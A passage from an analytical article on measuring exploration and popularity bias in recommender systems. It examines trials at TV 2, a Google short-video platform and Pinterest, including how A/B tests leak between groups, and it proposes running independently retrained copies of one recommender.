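The usual settings from earlier research turned out to do very little. Reordering a list of ten mostly changed the films near the end, and not enough users scrolled that far. When the researchers counted the top 20% of films as popular, they classed most users as fans of popular films, and fewer than 30% of the test group got any change. They therefore reordered only the first five films and used a stricter definition of "popular". The main trial had three periods, each with a different version:

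| Period | Version | Click rate, usual system | Click rate, reordered | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 December to 19 January | Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| 19 January to 23 February | Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | -4.18% |
| 1 to 29 March | Less popular films inserted at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

The p-values were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02, but these come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, leaving only the third result significant at the 5% level. In that period, the service ignored predicted relevance when it chose the replacement films, and people still clicked slightly more. Klimashevskaia and colleagues think users may have been curious about films they hadn't seen before.

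It's less clear whether viewing became less concentrated. In the first period, the group with reordered lists watched 2,884 different films, compared with 2,545 in the other group. But the group with reordered lists was recommended only 2,682 different films, so its members must have found some of what they watched elsewhere on the service. The number of different films watched can also rise while the biggest hits keep the same share of viewing, and the study doesn't report a Gini coefficient.

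Other trials are unlikely to fill this gap, because the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) found no other field test of this kind of correction.

### How the treatment reaches the control group

Both groups at TV 2 got their films from the same underlying system. If TV 2 retrained it on everyone's choices during the trial, what one group watched also affected what the other group saw. This leakage is a particular problem for trials of exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain.

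Suppose the usual recommender would never show a certain new video. The platform shows it to 200 people in the exploration group, and 80 like it. An established video would have pleased 100 of them, so exploration has resulted in 20 fewer likes. The same model is trained on both groups' choices, and it now learns what kind of person likes the new video. It recommends the video to 10,000 such people in each group, and 6,000 in each group like it.

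The video ends with 6,080 likes in the exploration group and 6,000 in the control group. An ordinary A/B test would attribute only the 80-like difference to exploration, although the video would have had no likes without it. Exploration also lost 20 likes, all in the exploration group, while both groups benefited equally from what the model learned. The test would therefore understate the benefit of exploration.

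Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe this problem on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They add that an exploration group usually gets 1% to 5% of the traffic, which is often too little to change the shared training data much. An ordinary test can then miss the benefit of exploration in both groups.

### Splitting the videos as well as the users

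Their solution is to divide the videos between the groups too:

| | First set of videos | Second set of videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control users | See them through the usual recommender | Never see them |
| Exploration users | Never see them | See them through the usual recommender, plus slots reserved for new and little-watched videos |

The treatment and control groups see separate sets of videos, so a video that succeeds through exploration can't gain viewers in the control group. Su and colleagues usually put all of a creator's videos in the same set, because one successful video could otherwise help the creator's videos in the other set.

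The share of videos explored has to match the share of users taking part. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos and enough exploration slots to show each one 100 times when all users take part. If 5% of users take part and explore all 1,000 videos, each video gets five showings, too few to make much difference. If they explore only 50 videos, each gets 100 showings, as in a full launch.

To measure success, Su and colleagues first let a video leave exploration once it had enough positive responses, then counted the responses it got afterwards without help. The number of videos that passed each threshold was higher in the exploration group:

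| Positive responses after exploration | Time allowed | Increase in number of videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

This is strong evidence that a lack of early exposure had held back many potentially popular videos. The increase was about 50% even at 10 million responses, so exploration produced major successes as well as minor ones. Part of the gain came from creators, who made more successful videos when their work was in the exploration group.

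Su and colleagues treat the later responses as a sign of quality, but those responses still depend on how often the recommender shows each video. Among videos with at least 10,000 responses, the distribution had nearly the same shape in both groups. There were therefore more hits of every size, but this doesn't mean that popularity became more equal.

Su and colleagues ran another trial to isolate what the model learns about users' tastes in general, which dividing the videos doesn't do. They stored the two groups' responses separately and trained one model on each. They then used each model in the same recommender, without exploration, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on the exploration group's data made less uncertain predictions, and its users were more satisfied. The gain in satisfaction, which they report only in a graph, kept growing over three months.

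### Pinterest's objections, and its alternative

Pinterest decided against splitting its items in this way. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would take too many resources to divide the catalogue consistently across the home feed, search and related items, each of which has several systems for finding candidates. Users in the trial would also get a worse service because they could see only a small part of the catalogue, and their behaviour would then be a poor guide to how people use the full service. Splitting the items would also reduce the number of trials Pinterest could run at once.

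Pinterest keeps a group of users who see only items created before the trial began. Everyone else also sees newer items, but Pinterest removes an equal number of items at random from their catalogue so that they don't benefit from a larger one. In 2025, access to new items increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that this was 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America, which implies that other sessions there increased by about 3.5%.

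The paper's larger percentages are easy to misread. For example, the gain in successful sessions in North America grew by 24% from 2024 to 2025. That figure is the growth in the gain, not in the sessions themselves, so the gain could have risen from 2.8% to 3.5%.

The comparison also combines the value of having new items with the value of exploring them well. Shoppers who can't see this year's products would probably buy less even if Pinterest had no exploration system. Measuring the effect of exploration alone would require giving both groups access to the same new items.

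Pinterest still uses ordinary A/B tests for quicker decisions. In these tests, it counts saves, clicks and other positive responses to items it hasn't yet shown enough to judge. Gudmundsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit can leak into the control group, which makes the measured gain too small. They consider the leakage minor because an item drops out of the count the day after it gets enough responses, and because users in the two groups mostly see different items.

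One of Pinterest's methods adds a bonus to an item's score, equal to

α / √(1 + β × number of showings).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, for instance, the bonus is 0.10 for a new item, 0.07 after 100 showings and 0.03 after 1,000. For related items, the bonus increased positive responses to little-shown items by 3.1%. A bonus that also depends on the item's features added another 5.3%.

Giving the ranking model better information increased those responses by 18.5%. The changes included adding descriptions of each item's content, some from a model that links images and text, so the system could recommend a new item before anyone had responded to it. Pinterest also hid some of the items' past response counts during training to make the model rely on them less. Better predictions for new items reduce the need to explore by showing them at random.

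### What exploration costs and what it gains

Su and colleagues report that showing uncertain items often reduces engagement at first, but they give no figure for how much their reserved slots reduced it. They also report users' responses to a gentler method, the neural linear bandit. For each video, it estimates how uncertain its prediction is and draws a random value from the likely range. It then ranks the videos by those values.

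Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 40% chance of finishing a familiar video, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a 35% chance of finishing a new one, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new video ranks first about 31% of the time. If more data reduce its standard deviation to 2 while its prediction stays at 35%, it ranks first only 4% of the time, so exploration declines automatically as the system learns.

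In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, this method increased positive responses to new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users, which Su and colleagues estimate with a model of survey answers, also rose. The effect on the catalogue was much smaller than with reserved slots. In a trial that split both users and videos, the number of videos with more than 100 later responses in a week rose by 5.3%, compared with 119.4% for the slots.

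Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks to test whether a wider choice of successful videos increases users' satisfaction. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was larger when they hid more videos. They infer that exploration benefits users in the long run because it makes more videos discoverable. This evidence is indirect because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and losing those could hurt users more than gaining the same number of newly discovered videos would help them.

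At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues report that later gains outweigh the initial loss, but they show this only in a graph. In TV 2's trial, inserting less popular films at random immediately raised clicks by an estimated 2.25%, but the trial didn't measure whether those films later became popular. None of these studies gives figures for both the short-term loss and the later gain from the same change, so we can't calculate how long exploration takes to make up for the initial loss.

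### Running the same recommender more than once

None of these five platforms ran several independently retrained copies of the same recommender, so their trials can't measure how much item rankings vary between runs. Su and colleagues came closest, with a trial that trained models on separate data. But only one group had exploration, so any difference in which videos succeeded could be due to exploration, chance or both. The researchers also trained five versions of part of the ranking model with different random seeds, but they used them together to estimate uncertainty and didn't give each version its own users and history.

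A platform could adapt that trial by treating every group the same. It would assign users at random to, say, eight groups, give each group the same catalogue and recommender, and retrain each group's copy only on that group's choices. It would also need to keep any displayed popularity counts separate, as Music Lab did. Splitting the videos between groups would not work, because each video would then have only one history.

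The groups would have to be large. A copy of the recommender that serves 5% of a platform's users collects about a twentieth as many responses to each item, so chance has more influence on its early recommendations. Small copies could therefore make the full platform look more unstable than it is. Running the trial with groups of several sizes would show how quickly instability declines as the number of users grows.
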